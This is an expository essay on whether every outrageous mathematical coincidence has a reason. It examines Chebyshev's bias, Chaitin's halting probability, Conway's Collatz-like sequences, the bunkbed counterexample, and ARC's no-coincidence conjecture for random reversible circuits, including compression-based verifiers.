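*Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (Hayani, 2025) studies a different version of the bias, in which each prime $p$ counts as $1/\sqrt{p}$ instead of 1, reducing the influence of large primes. It shows that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the remainder-3 side leads this weighted race for 100% of values of $x$, meaning that the fraction of exceptions tends to zero. The hypothesis has now been proved, so this result is unconditional. ARC's 2025 remark that the only proof of the bias was conditional is therefore out of date for the weighted race, though still correct for the original one.

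Assuming linear independence here is like presuming independence in a heuristic argument. Nobody knows of a relation among the heights of the zeros, so one calculates as if there were none. Such a presumption can be wrong. Mathematicians also study prime races in which polynomials that do not factor take the place of primes. *Ties in Function Field Prime Races* (2026) describes examples found by Cha in which the counterpart of linear independence fails, and others in which the bias points the opposite way. The squares of primes are a good reason for Chebyshev's bias, but an undiscovered relation among the zeros could still change the percentage.

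The squares of primes also explain an apparent counterexample to Gowers's principle. The number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, is close to a smooth function, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, and stays below it until $x$ is near $1.4 \times 10^{316}$. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (DeDeo, 2024) treats the location of that first crossing as an extraordinary coincidence, since no one has found a reason for it. But the formula for $\mathrm{li}(x) - \pi(x)$ has the same form as the one above, with the same 1 from the squares of primes. Its waves are smaller, because the lowest zero is at a height of about 14.1 instead of 6.0. Under the same two assumptions, *The centre of mass of the primes* (Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi, 2026) gives the fraction of the time that $\pi(x)$ is ahead of $\mathrm{li}(x)$ as 0.00000026. This explains why the first crossing comes so late, and its exact position has no further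 property that needs explaining.

### Coincidences with proofs

The thirteenth digits of π and $e$, counting the digit before the decimal point, are both 9. Anyone can prove both facts by calculating the digits, but nobody expects a connection between them. This fits the philosopher Marc Lange's account of mathematical coincidence, in which two facts agree by coincidence when no single proof explains them together, though each may have its own proof.

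By contrast, DeDeo imagines an advanced civilisation telling us that the Goldbach conjecture fails, and that the number at which it fails is $R(6,6)$. This is the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either six who all know one another or six who are all strangers. It has nothing obvious to do with primes, and one could in principle check the two facts separately. DeDeo thinks everyone would still be sure they were connected.

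Mathematicians act on this expectation. Gowers describes how they search Neil Sloane's large database of number sequences for the first few terms of a sequence they have met in their own work. If it matches one from a distant field, they guess, often correctly, that the two are the same and try to find out why.

A proof can also establish a fact without explaining it. Suppose the Goldbach conjecture failed at some even number $n$ a thousand digits long. One could prove this by listing every prime $p$ below $n$ and checking that $n - p$ is never prime. The list would have more than $10^{996}$ entries, and each would look like a separate coincidence. DeDeo concludes that a proof this long cannot be a good reason, and he considers a weaker form of Gowers's principle, in which every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably short proof. ARC's view is less strict in one respect, because it allows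 the reason to be a heuristic argument where no proof exists.

A proof can be hard to understand for reasons other than its length. In 2026 an internal version of Claude proved that more than 67.25% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are simple and lie on the critical line. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, found the argument intricate and its main mechanism "not immediately transparent". Although the result was already proved, he thought a clearer reason was worth finding, and he replaced the proof's matrix methods with a single inequality and an existing theorem about the spacing of zeros.

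A long first proof also does not mean that there is no short one. Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Rubinstein reports that five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. This helps the believers' case, because a short reason may seem to be missing only because no one has looked for long, though it cannot show that every long proof has a short replacement.

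### How much luck to allow for

Hilton's standard for an outrageous coincidence gives a rule for deciding when to expect a reason. If a statement takes $b$ bits to specify, there are $2^b$ possible statements of that length. If each has probability $p$ of being true by chance, luck should make about

$$2^b \times p$$

of them true. When $p$ is far below $2^{-b}$, this number is close to zero, and any statement that turns out to be true should have a reason.

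In Hilton's ten-bit example, about ten of the 1,024 statements should be true by chance. If a hundred were true, the excess would need an explanation, even though no single statement would be remarkable. If each statement had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, even one true statement would need an explanation, because only about one in a million such collections would contain one by chance.

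Gowers's example $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ passes this test easily. It lies within $7.5 \times 10^{-13}$ of a whole number, and a random number has a chance of about $1.5 \times 10^{-12}$ of being that close. With three bits for each constant or operation and eight for the number 163, the expression takes about 23 bits. There are roughly eight million expressions of that length, so the expected number of such near misses among them is about 0.00001. The rule therefore predicts that this near miss has a reason, and there is a known one in number theory.

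Six 9s in a row appear within the first thousand digits of π. A run of six identical digits could start at about a thousand places and use any of ten digits, which gives about 10,000 possible runs. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, so the expected number is 0.01. The run is less suspicious than this figure suggests, because many other patterns, such as 123456, would have seemed just as striking. Gowers calls it surprising, but not enough to demand an explanation.

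The rule depends on how one counts bits, and anyone who picks a language after seeing the result can make almost any pattern look simple. Gowers's rough definition of a miracle also requires a low probability in advance and a very simple description, and he admits that he has no exact account of simplicity. Hilton is not sure that Gowers has quite the same standard in mind. ARC's circuits make simplicity easier to measure, because a list of gates is a fixed language and P is a fixed property.

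### Reasons and predictions

Expecting a reason for a pattern is different from expecting the pattern to continue. Suppose that 3 made up 11% of the first million digits of π instead of 10%. For random digits, the chance of such an excess is about $10^{-236}$. By induction, we would expect the excess to continue. The no-coincidence principle implies that the excess has a reason, but as Hilton points out, that reason might imply either that the excess continues or that it stops. If the excess continued for no reason, the inductive prediction would be correct but the principle would be false.

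One of Gowers's puzzles shows a pattern and its reason parting ways. Put $m$ points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same place inside the circle. For one to five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Induction suggests 32 for six points, but the answer is 31. The formula is

$$\binom{m-1}{0} + \binom{m-1}{1} + \binom{m-1}{2} + \binom{m-1}{3} + \binom{m-1}{4},$$

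where $\binom{m-1}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ things from $m-1$. The full list of such numbers, from $j = 0$ to $j = m-1$, always adds up to $2^{m-1}$. Up to five points, the five terms include the whole list. With six points one term is missing, and it equals 1. So the doubling has a reason, and the same reason predicts where it ends.

Gowers also uses the principle to choose between predictions that fit the evidence equally well. One rival to the Goldbach conjecture is that no power of $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ is a sum of two primes but every other even number above 2 is. Every even number checked so far fits both conjectures. Yet nobody believes the rival, and Gowers explains that it would be false if the primes behaved as expected, while the original could be false only through an outrageous coincidence.

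Induction can also support the principle itself. Mathematicians usually find reasons for outrageous coincidences, so perhaps reasons always exist. Hilton mentions this argument, and it is probably the best direct evidence for the principle. However, the sample is biased. DeDeo notes that the examples tend to be famous and easy to state, whereas everyday research may involve many true statements that a mathematician fails to prove and then drops. Coincidences with no reason would also be hard to recognise and would seldom reach the literature.

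### What small circuits can show

For circuits, the direct evidence is ARC's experiment with small reversible circuits that have P. Neyman's public description is only a couple of sentences long. It omits the size and number of the circuits, how ARC chose them, and what test a structure had to pass to count as obvious.

These details affect how much the result means. The last-wire pattern already makes obvious structure likely in such draws, and a more general pattern makes it likelier still. Take circuits with $n$ layers, as in the question that Neyman was answering, and follow one of the last $n$ input bits. The probability that a random gate passes the bit on intact, either unchanged or flipped, to one of its three output wires is 3/35. If every gate on the bit's path does so, the number of flips is odd and the bit finishes on one of the last $n$ wires, then the circuit has P. There are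 $n$ such bits to follow, so the share of circuits with this structure is roughly

$$\frac{n}{6}\left(\frac{3}{35}\right)^n.$$

At $n = 4$ this is about 1 in 28,000, roughly 500 times the chance estimate for P. At $n = 10$ it is about 1 in 28 billion, whereas the chance estimate is $10^{-445}$. So at all but the smallest sizes, a circuit drawn at random from those with P should nearly always contain a copied bit or some even more common structure. An observer would therefore find obvious structure whether or not ARC's conjecture was true. A better test would be to exclude every circuit with a copied bit and look for reasons that the rest have P.

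The formula also suggests that the circuits were very small. If ARC drew circuits at random and kept those with P, it would have needed millions of draws for each circuit it kept at $n = 7$ and billions at $n = 10$, unless other structures are much more common. Larger circuits can perform long computations whose effects are far harder to see than a single copied bit. Neyman said that for larger circuits, ARC relies mostly on the intuition behind Gowers's principle.

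## The case that some mathematical truths hold for no reason

Not everyone shares Gowers's intuition. In *Paradoxes of Randomness*, Chaitin (2001) says he discovered that some mathematical facts are true for no reason, by accident. He means the binary digits of a number he calls omega, or Ω.

### The halting probability

Some computer programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, which of the two will happen. Ω is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses choose its bits. The computer reads one bit at a time, and a new toss supplies each bit it needs. A particular program $p$ of $|p|$ bits therefore comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$, and adding these up over all programs that halt gives

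$$\Omega = \sum_{p \text{ halts}} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no halting program is the beginning of a longer one. This keeps the sum below 1. In *The Limits of Reason* (2006), Chaitin imagines a computer with only three halting programs, 110, 11100 and 11110. Its Ω is $1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16$, or 0.0011 in binary. A real programming language has infinitely many halting programs, so its Ω has infinitely many digits, which differ between languages. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) argues that Ω is not strictly a probability over the infinite list of programs, but Chaitin's reasoning depends only on the sum.

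The first $N$ bits of Ω would reveal which programs of up to $N$ bits halt. Suppose we run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ halts. The total approaches Ω from below and never exceeds it. Once it reaches the number formed by Ω's first $N$ bits, it is less than $2^{-N}$ below Ω. If a program of up to $N$ bits halted after that, it would add at least $2^{-N}$ and push the total past Ω. So any program of up to $N$ bits that is still running will never halt.

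No program much shorter than $N$ bits can print the first $N$ bits of Ω. If one could, a slightly longer program, still under $N$ bits, could use those bits to find every halting program of up to $N$ bits, collect their outputs, and print the first string not among them. This is a contradiction, because that program's own output would be among the ones it collected.

The same limit applies to mathematical theories. Suppose that a theory with no false theorems settles $m$ bits of Ω, at scattered positions up to the $N$th. A fixed program of $c$ bits can search the theory's proofs until it has found those $m$ bits. To print all of the first $N$ bits, it needs only the number $m$ and the $N - m$ missing bits, for a total of about

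$$N - m + 2\log_2 m + c.$$

This total cannot be much less than $N$, so $m$ cannot be much more than $2\log_2 m + c$. If $c$ and the allowance in "much less" added up to 10,000 bits, the theory could settle at most about 10,027 bits of Ω. Adding axioms raises this limit, but any theory whose proofs a computer can check has a limit.

Chaitin compares this with the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz's principle that everything true is true for a reason. Leibniz also held that a theory must be simpler than the data it explains, because otherwise one could fit a theory to anything. The first $N$ bits of Ω cannot be derived from anything much shorter, so by this standard they have no explanation. Chaitin concludes that the only way to "prove" the values of most of these bits is to assume them as axioms.

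### What Chaitin's critics dispute

The theorem is not in doubt, but critics object to the phrase "for no reason". The logician Torkel Franzén criticised Chaitin's work in a chapter of his 2005 book *Gödel's Theorem*, which Zach reviewed. In the mailing-list discussion *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, Koskensilta (2006) reports that Franzén thought it unclear what it would mean for something in mathematics to be true for a reason or for no reason. Koskensilta adds that a bit of Ω is 0 or 1 for a reason, namely that certain programs halt and others do not.

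In *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, the philosopher of logic Raatikainen (2006) quotes a passage in which Chaitin equates the reason for a mathematical truth with its proof. He replies that Chaitin confuses having no proof at all with having no proof from one set of axioms. Every bit of Ω can be proved in some system, even if only one that takes the bit as an axiom. Raatikainen is also dissatisfied with Chaitin's other definition, that a truth has no reason if nothing simpler implies it, because many elegant theorems follow only from axioms more complicated than themselves, and nobody would call those theorems accidents.

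Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, also shows how much depends on the programming language. Suppose its designer gives the code 0 to a program that never halts, and the codes 10, 110, 1110 and so on to a very long list of programs that a chosen theory can prove do halt. Then Ω begins

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots,$$

which is just below one half, or 0.0111… in binary. The theory can settle as many of those 1s as the designer likes, so the number of bits it settles is no measure of its strength. Raatikainen also points out that a deterministic process can generate Ω if it may revise each digit a finite number of times. The running total above is such a process, although nobody can tell when a given digit has stopped changing.

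Koskensilta's reason is correct but not short. The list of halting programs that determines the first $N$ bits of Ω contains at least as much information as the bits themselves. Like a table of a circuit's output on every input, it gives the answer without explaining it. Chaitin is right that long stretches of Ω have no reason, in ARC's sense of the word.

### Whether the bits of Ω are coincidences

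Still, Gowers's principle applies only to outrageous coincidences, and the bits of Ω are not surprising. Each of the thousand statements "the $k$th bit of Ω is 1", for $k$ from 1 to 1,000, has an even chance of being true, so about 500 should be. By Hilton's rule, which compares the number of true statements with the number expected by luck, nothing here needs explaining.

Ω's randomness rules out outrageous patterns in its digits, except those that come from the choice of language. If 60% of its first million bits were 1s, a standard code could store them in about 971,000 bits, saving 29,000. But no program can shorten the first $N$ bits of Ω by more than a fixed amount, however large $N$ is. The long run of 1s in Raatikainen's example comes from the choice of language. It would be astonishing in a number chosen at random, but it has a short explanation, which is that the designer gave the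 short codes to programs known to halt.

Ω therefore shows that some mathematical facts have no short reason, but it does not provide an example of a coincidence without one. Refuting Gowers's principle would require a fact that was both very improbable and inexplicable. A reader of ARC's post described a position that accepts both sides' examples, in which some things are simply true, but only when their truth is not very surprising.

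### Conway's probvious statements

In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013), John Conway looked for truths without proofs much closer to ordinary arithmetic. He started from the Collatz problem, in which a positive whole number is halved if it is even, and otherwise multiplied by 3 and increased by 1, over and over. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on, reaching 1 after 16 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Scientific American repeats a story that everybody at Yale worked on it for a month during the Cold War without success.

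Conway's own example is a similar rule that can also run backwards. If $n$ is even, replace it with $3n/2$. If $n$ is odd, replace it with $3n/4$ rounded to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, the sequence is

$$8,\ 12,\ 18,\ 27,\ 20,\ 30,\ 45,\ 34,\ 51,\ 38,\ \ldots$$

Some numbers soon return to where they started. For example, 4 goes to 6, 9, 7, 5 and back to 4. Conway believed that 8 never returns, and that no one will ever prove it.

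His evidence is a heuristic argument. If large numbers are even half the time, half the moves multiply the number by 3/2 and half by 3/4, so a typical move multiplies it by $\sqrt{9/8}$, or about 1.06. After 200,000 moves the number should be around $10^{5115}$. Conway reports that it does pass $10^{5000}$.

The same model shows how unlikely a return is. The average of 1 divided by the multiplier is

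$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23 + \tfrac43\right) = 1,$$

and by a standard theorem about fair games, this means that the chance of ever shrinking by a factor of $F$ is at most $1/F$. The chance of falling from $10^{5000}$ back to 8 is therefore below $10^{-4999}$. Conway proposed the word "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious", for claims of this type.

Conway also reported that along the sequence starting from 82, the number shrinks by a factor of more than 75,989 over 227 moves, when it should have grown by a factor of nearly $2^{19}$. He admitted that this casts some doubt on the probabilistic argument. But under the model, any particular move has a chance of up to 1 in 75,989 of starting such a fall. His graph follows six sequences for 20,000 moves in each direction, or 240,000 moves in all, so one fall of that size somewhere in the graph is not surprising.

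Conway expects no proof because the chance of an accidental return is tiny but positive, and he sees no reason why a proof should rule it out. He did prove unprovability for a more elaborate game, whose rule is a list of 24 fractions. Each move multiplies the current number by the first fraction that gives a whole number. Games of this type can imitate any computer program, including one that searches for a contradiction in a given set of axioms. With a suitable starting number, the game reaches 1 only if the search succeeds. If the axioms are consistent, the game never reaches 1, but the axioms cannot prove this because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, they cannot prove their own consistency. John Rickard later reduced the list to seven fractions.

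Conway had only a judgement about 8 and about the Collatz problem itself. He first thought there was a slight chance that the Collatz conjecture was unsettleable, but in a 2012 postscript he called this very likely. There he considered numbers near $10^{100}$ that rise, fall again, and have at least about a $10^{-100}$ chance of landing exactly where they began. He thought it extremely unlikely that any proof excludes every such accident.

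This last step is the weakest. A small positive probability in a model does not rule out a proof, since the model leaves out whatever the proof would use. Conway himself mentions the circle method, which has often turned probabilistic predictions about whole numbers into theorems, such as Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

If Conway is right, a statement can be true without having a proof, but this does not refute Gowers's principle. The growth of a typical sequence is reason enough to believe that 8 never returns. The short cycles might need explaining, and they have an explanation. The longest one known to Conway starts at 44 and takes 12 moves, five from even numbers and seven from odd ones. Without rounding, these moves would multiply the number by $3^{12}/2^{19}$, or about 1.0136. The cycle can close because this ratio happens to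 be close to 1, so rounding can remove the extra 1.4%.

ARC cites Conway's paper for the distinction between proofs and heuristic arguments, and applies the same reasoning to its own conjecture. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having property P by luck. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works.

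### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In the comments on ARC's post, one critic called the general no-coincidence principle almost certainly false. The critic argued that some patterns hold for a long time and then break, that some truths have only astronomically long proofs, and that it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

The point about proofs rests on Gödel's speed-up theorem. For any reasonable system of axioms that covers arithmetic, there are theorems with short proofs in a stronger system but only enormously long ones in the original. An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in system $S$ with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols." If $S$ proves only truths, the sentence is true, because such a proof would make it false. It can also be proved in $S$, by checking that no string of fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols is a proof of it, but every proof in $S$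 has at least $10^{100}$ symbols.

Yet the sentence has a short reason, which is that $S$ does not prove falsehoods. Its proofs are enormous because they are restricted to $S$, and someone who trusts $S$ can see in a few lines why the sentence is true.

ARC replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument and that its verifier $V$ need not treat the advice as a proof. The critic answered that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel sentence, which would look like a coincidence to anyone using that system.

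For ARC's conjecture, the analogue of such a sentence would be a circuit $C$ that reads its input as an advice string $\pi$ and violates P exactly when $V$ accepts $C$ with $\pi$. If $C$ had P, no advice would make $V$ accept it, and the conjecture would fail for that verifier. This usual Gödel construction does not refute the conjecture, for two reasons. First, $V$'s running time may be much larger than the size of the circuit it checks, so in general $C$ is too small to contain a copy of $V$ working on $C$. Second, even if $C$ existed, a verifier that accepts every circuit with P could still satisfy the conjecture. $C$ would lack P and $V$ would accept it by mistake, but the conjecture allows such mistakes as long as they are rare among random circuits. These obstacles do not rule out a refutation by some other construction.

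Another reader pointed out that a counterexample would be hard to exhibit even if one exists. It would take an infinite family of circuits that have P but no short advice. But a single proof that every circuit in the family has P could serve as the advice, with small changes from one circuit to the next. ARC agreed, but added that someone might prove that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

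### Computational irreducibility

The same critic appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that for many simple systems, the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Wolfram's usual examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that all update by one fixed rule based on neighbouring cells. Some automata with very short rules produce patterns that nobody knows how to predict. The critic concluded that most mathematical truths have no better explanation than that someone checked them, and that π is a misleading example because mathematicians choose to study unusually orderly objects. Since Turing's theorem rules out a general test for which objects are orderly, mathematicians have only their taste to guide that choice.

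Hilton replied with his rule, which uses the length of a statement, rather than taste, to decide whether it needs a reason. An automaton that stops after exactly 100 steps needs no reason, because there are so many automata that some should do so by luck. By contrast, suppose that Conway's rule and the starting number 8 took 100 bits to write down. There are about $10^{30}$ descriptions of that length. If each behaved like Conway's sequence, with a $10^{-4999}$ chance of returning from $10^{5000}$, none should return by luck.

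Another reader voted against the conjecture, reasoning that a coincidence will eventually happen if the universe has enough chances. Whether it will depends on how fast the probability of a coincidence shrinks as circuits grow. For ARC's random circuits, the number expected to have P by luck falls so quickly that the sum over the infinitely many sizes from $n = 16$ upwards is only about $10^{-555}$.

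Hilton's rule works less well for the critic's own examples because it requires an estimate of how likely an outcome is by chance. Such an estimate is available for random reversible circuits if they behave like random permutations. Nobody has a comparable default for an arbitrary automaton that runs for a trillion steps and then stops, so it is unclear whether the late stop is an outrageous coincidence or an ordinary event. Without that default, nobody can confirm or refute the critic's expectation that some Collatz-like systems violate the principle.

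### Patterns that fail late

The bunkbed conjecture, which Pieter Kasteleyn proposed in 1985, shows how a pattern can fail far beyond the range of any test. It concerns a network of points and lines with an identical copy directly above it, where vertical posts join some of the points to their copies. Each line within the two levels is deleted with probability 1/2, and all the posts remain. The conjecture is that a point $u$ on the lower level is at least as likely to stay connected to another lower point $v$ as to $v'$, the copy of $v$ above it. This seems obvious, since reaching $v'$ also requires a change of level.

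In *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025) gave a counterexample with 7,222 points on each level and three posts. The two probabilities differ by less than $10^{-4331}$. Before finding the counterexample, they had checked every connected network of up to eight points and used a neural network to search networks of 20 and 30 points, and all the results favoured the conjecture.

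The failure has a reason that can be checked by hand. Lawrence Hollom had studied a version in which each connection joins three points and survives on either the lower or the upper level, depending on a coin toss. He found an arrangement of ten points and six triple connections for which 12 of the 64 possible outcomes connect the start to the end on the same level, while 13 connect it to the end's copy on the other level.

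Gladkov and colleagues replaced each triple connection with a network of 1,205 points that imitates it, but only in rare outcomes. In nearly all other outcomes, same-level and cross-level connections cancel exactly. The difference comes from cases in which all six replacements imitate a triple connection at once. Each does so with probability about $10^{-722}$, and the difference is so small because it depends on the product of six such probabilities. They later calculated that a smaller version with 82 points also works, with a difference of around $10^{-47}$.

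Unlike Conway's claim about 8, the bunkbed conjecture had no probabilistic estimate behind it, and nobody had argued that a counterexample would be an outrageous coincidence. People believed it because it seemed natural and survived every test, and Gowers's principle does not justify such beliefs. Its refutation, like those of the hardness conjectures, is a warning against concluding that no reason exists because nobody has found one.

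Skewes's number, the critic's example of a pattern that breaks late, is the point near $10^{316}$ where the count of primes first overtakes $\mathrm{li}(x)$. Mathematicians knew why the pattern breaks long before they knew where. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes infinitely often, although $\mathrm{li}(x)$ was ahead in every table available at the time. In 1933 Stanley Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, gave the first upper bound for the first change, about $10^{10^{10^{34}}}$.

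Both failures had reasons, but people are more likely to find failures that have reasons. Littlewood found his by analysing the zeros of the zeta function, and Gladkov and colleagues built theirs from Hollom's arrangement. If some other network of 7,222 points violated the bunkbed conjecture by $10^{-4331}$ for no reason, detecting the violation by random sampling would take roughly $10^{8662}$ trials.

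## Whether the formal statement captures explanation

The formal statement of ARC's conjecture contains no reference to reasons, though believers and sceptics both treat it as a claim about them. The circuits that a verifier accepts on some short advice form a set in NP, because the advice is a certificate. So the conjecture amounts to the claim that some set in NP contains every circuit with property P and at most 1% of random circuits. Such a set could exist for reasons unrelated to explanation.

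The Alignment Research Center wants a verifier that judges each circuit by a structural explanation, and it calls the formal statement an imperfect attempt to capture that aim.

### Meeting the requirements without explaining anything

Read literally, the statement has a loophole that ARC's post does not discuss. All of ARC's random circuits have exactly $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, so a verifier can count the layers and accept any circuit with a different number. It would accept a single row of NOT gates because it has only one layer, without checking that it flips the last $n$ bits. Defining random circuits at every depth would close the loophole. The loophole does not make the hard part easier, since adding gates that do nothing gives any shorter circuit the standard shape. The calculations below therefore concern circuits of that shape.

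ARC worries that a clever verifier could succeed by sampling. A simple one already comes close if copied bits are the most common cause of P, as the earlier estimate suggests. At $n = 100$, the verifier could run the circuit on thirty fixed inputs and accept if one of the last hundred output bits is always the opposite of one of the last hundred input bits. There are 10,000 pairs to compare, and a random circuit should show such a pair with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. A circuit that copies one of those input bits, flipped, to one of those output bits is always accepted. This verifier would accept most circuits with P without using any advice. It falls short only because the conjecture requires it to accept all of them, including rare ones with subtler structure.

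### The circuit that ignores its first n bits

ARC gives an example of a circuit that a verifier should accept even though it may lack P. The circuit does nothing with its first $n$ bits and has no discernible structure on the other $2n$. An input that ends in $n$ zeros then has only $n$ bits that matter, so there are $2^n$ cases to consider instead of $2^{2n}$. Each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that ends in $n$ zeros, and the probability that none does is about

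$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^n} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

About a third of these circuits should have P, and the verifier must accept every one that does. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell them from the rest, so ARC concludes that the ignored bits should be reason enough to accept. The verifier would then wrongly accept about 63% of these circuits. The conjecture allows these mistakes because such circuits are rare. Only 24 of the 40,320 possible gates ignore a given wire, so the probability that even one particular wire goes unused in all $n^2$ layers is $1680^{-n^2}$.

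Extending ARC's estimate shows how little an explanation of P may need to establish about the circuit. If the circuit ignores $k$ of its first $2n$ bits, the chance of P is about $e^{-2^{n-k}}$. For $n = 100$, this gives the following values.

| Bits ignored | Chance of P |
|---|---|
| 110 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 95 | 1 in 80 trillion |
| 90 | $10^{-445}$ |
| 80 | $10^{-455391}$ |

In the last row, P is extremely unlikely for any one circuit, but more than $10^{5900000}$ circuits of the standard shape ignore a given 80 bits. If the remaining wires behave randomly, more than $10^{5400000}$ of these circuits should have P. Apart from the ignored bits, they have it only by chance. A verifier cannot check them by brute force, because $2^{120}$ different cases remain. So it must accept a reason that still leaves P extremely unlikely for the individual circuit, and only makes P likely to occur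 somewhere among the circuits that share the same structure.

This weakens the link between acceptance and understanding. A person who learned that a circuit ignores 80 of its 300 bits would not expect it to have P, and would almost always be right.

### What independence from the axioms would mean

The conjecture would still be meaningful if it were independent of the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC), as ARC expects. Suppose a particular verifier has explicit limits on its running time and advice length, and is meant to work for every $n$ above some stated value. For each $n$, a computer could in principle test both of ARC's requirements by trying every circuit of the standard shape with every permitted advice string. If the verifier failed at some $n$, the record of that test would give a ZFC proof of the failure. So if ZFC cannot settle whether the verifier works, the verifier does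 work.

That standard argument from logic applies to one verifier at a time. The conjecture is only that some verifier works, and if a verifier missed a single circuit, anyone could repair it by adding that circuit as a special case. Refuting the conjecture means showing that every verifier fails at infinitely many sizes.

Independence would also affect the grounds for trusting a verifier. Without a proof that the verifier accepts every circuit with P, the evidence would be the no-coincidence principle itself and the fact that nobody had found a circuit with P that the verifier rejected. The verifier could then hardly provide separate support for the principle.

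### Compression as a substitute for explanation

The Alignment Research Center's current best guess is that certain kinds of compression are the best way to communicate structure, which suggests what the advice might look like. It hopes to use this idea to estimate how neural networks behave. Computer scientists often link compression with explanation. For example, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes both learning and compression as ways of asking whether data have a concise explanation.

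ARC has not published a verifier based on compression, but one is easy to construct. Let $M$ be the number of circuits of the standard shape on $3n$ bits, and number them from 0 to $M-1$. Naming one takes $\log_2 M$ bits, which is about 27.9 million at $n = 100$. The verifier treats the advice $\pi$ as a computer program and accepts a circuit $C$ if

- $\pi$ is at least 8 bits shorter than $\log_2 M$, and
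- $\pi$ prints the number of $C$ within a fixed polynomial time limit.

Few random circuits can pass. There are fewer than $2^{\ell+1}$ bit strings of length at most $\ell$, so with $\ell = \log_2 M - 8$ there are fewer than $M/128$ programs. Each prints at most one circuit, and all $M$ circuits are equally likely, so fewer than $1/128$ of random circuits, or 0.78%, have a program short enough to pass. If the required saving were seven bits instead of eight, the bound would be 1.6%. $M$ is not a power of two, because each gate has 40,320 possibilities, so if the verifier measured the saving from $\log_2 M$ rounded up, the bound could also rise to almost 1.6%.

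This verifier provably meets the requirement about random circuits. If every sufficiently large circuit with P also had a short, fast program, the conjecture would be true.

The familiar examples pass easily. In the last-wire pattern, each gate on that wire is one of 1,152 possibilities instead of 40,320, which saves about 5.1 bits per layer. At $n = 100$ the total saving is 51,000 bits, far more than the decoding instructions would take up. Circuits that ignore some of their bits save even more.

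Irrelevant regularities also pass. A circuit whose last ten layers repeat its first ten can be described with 28,000 fewer bits, but the repetition gives no reason to expect P. In a more extreme case, a pseudorandom generator chooses the gates. Such a generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. The verifier would accept the circuit if given the seed, but the seed would not explain P, and nobody without it could find any pattern in the circuit.

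A proof that every circuit with P is compressible would still show that P occurs only in circuits with some regularity, which is part of what Gowers's principle leads one to expect. But the proof would leave open whether that regularity is responsible for P.

### Short descriptions that take too long to decode

Many programs print a given string $x$, and the size of the smallest one is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a typical random string has complexity close to its own length. The choice of programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant. The program may run for any finite number of steps. The compression verifier relies on the time-bounded version $K^t(x)$, which counts only programs that finish within $t$ steps.

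Without the time limit, rarity alone would be enough. Let $p$ be the share of standard circuits that have P, and list those $pM$ circuits in order. To identify one, it is enough to give its position in the list, which takes

$$\log_2(pM) = \log_2 M - \log_2(1/p)$$

bits, plus a fixed number for the instructions. If $p$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, as ARC expects but has not proved, the saving eventually exceeds any fixed number of bits. If $p$ were $2^{-n}$, it would be 100 bits at $n = 100$. It cannot be much more than 35,000 bits, because copied bits alone make P at least that common.

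This applies a standard theorem to circuits. Vinodchandran and Zimand (2013) state the theorem in *On optimal language compression for sets in PSPACE/poly*: if a program can list the members of any given set, each member of length $m$ has a description only slightly longer than the logarithm of the number of members of that length.

Turning the position back into a circuit is difficult. The obvious program goes through the standard circuits one by one, tests each for P, and counts those that pass until it reaches the given position. At $n = 100$ there are about $10^{8400000}$ circuits, and confirming that a single one has P takes $2^{200}$ runs. The description is short, but a verifier could not run this program long enough to recover the circuit.

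A string with a short program often has no short program that is also fast. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) shows that among strings with very short programs, a constant fraction have no comparably short program that meets a given time limit. The proof starts with the strings of length $m$ that moderately short programs print within the limit. There are too few of these programs to print all $2^m$ strings, so some are left over. "The first string left over" is a very short description that a program can follow by exhaustive search, but no moderately short program prints that string within the limit.

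The same trick applies to the compression verifier. Suppose that at some $n$ it misses at least one circuit with P. Then "the first circuit with P that this verifier misses" specifies one circuit using only a copy of the verifier and the value of $n$. A counterexample could therefore have very low Kolmogorov complexity, unlike the bits of Chaitin's Ω, which have no short description however long the computation runs. The counterexample would instead have depth, Koppel's term in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* for the time needed to generate a string from its shortest description.

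The verifier must decode the string from its program quickly, but the program can be slow to find. Goldberg and colleagues note that deciding whether a string has a program of a given length and speed is in NP, because a proposed program can be checked by running it. If secure cryptography exists, no efficient algorithm decides this in general.

### Theorems about compressing rare sets

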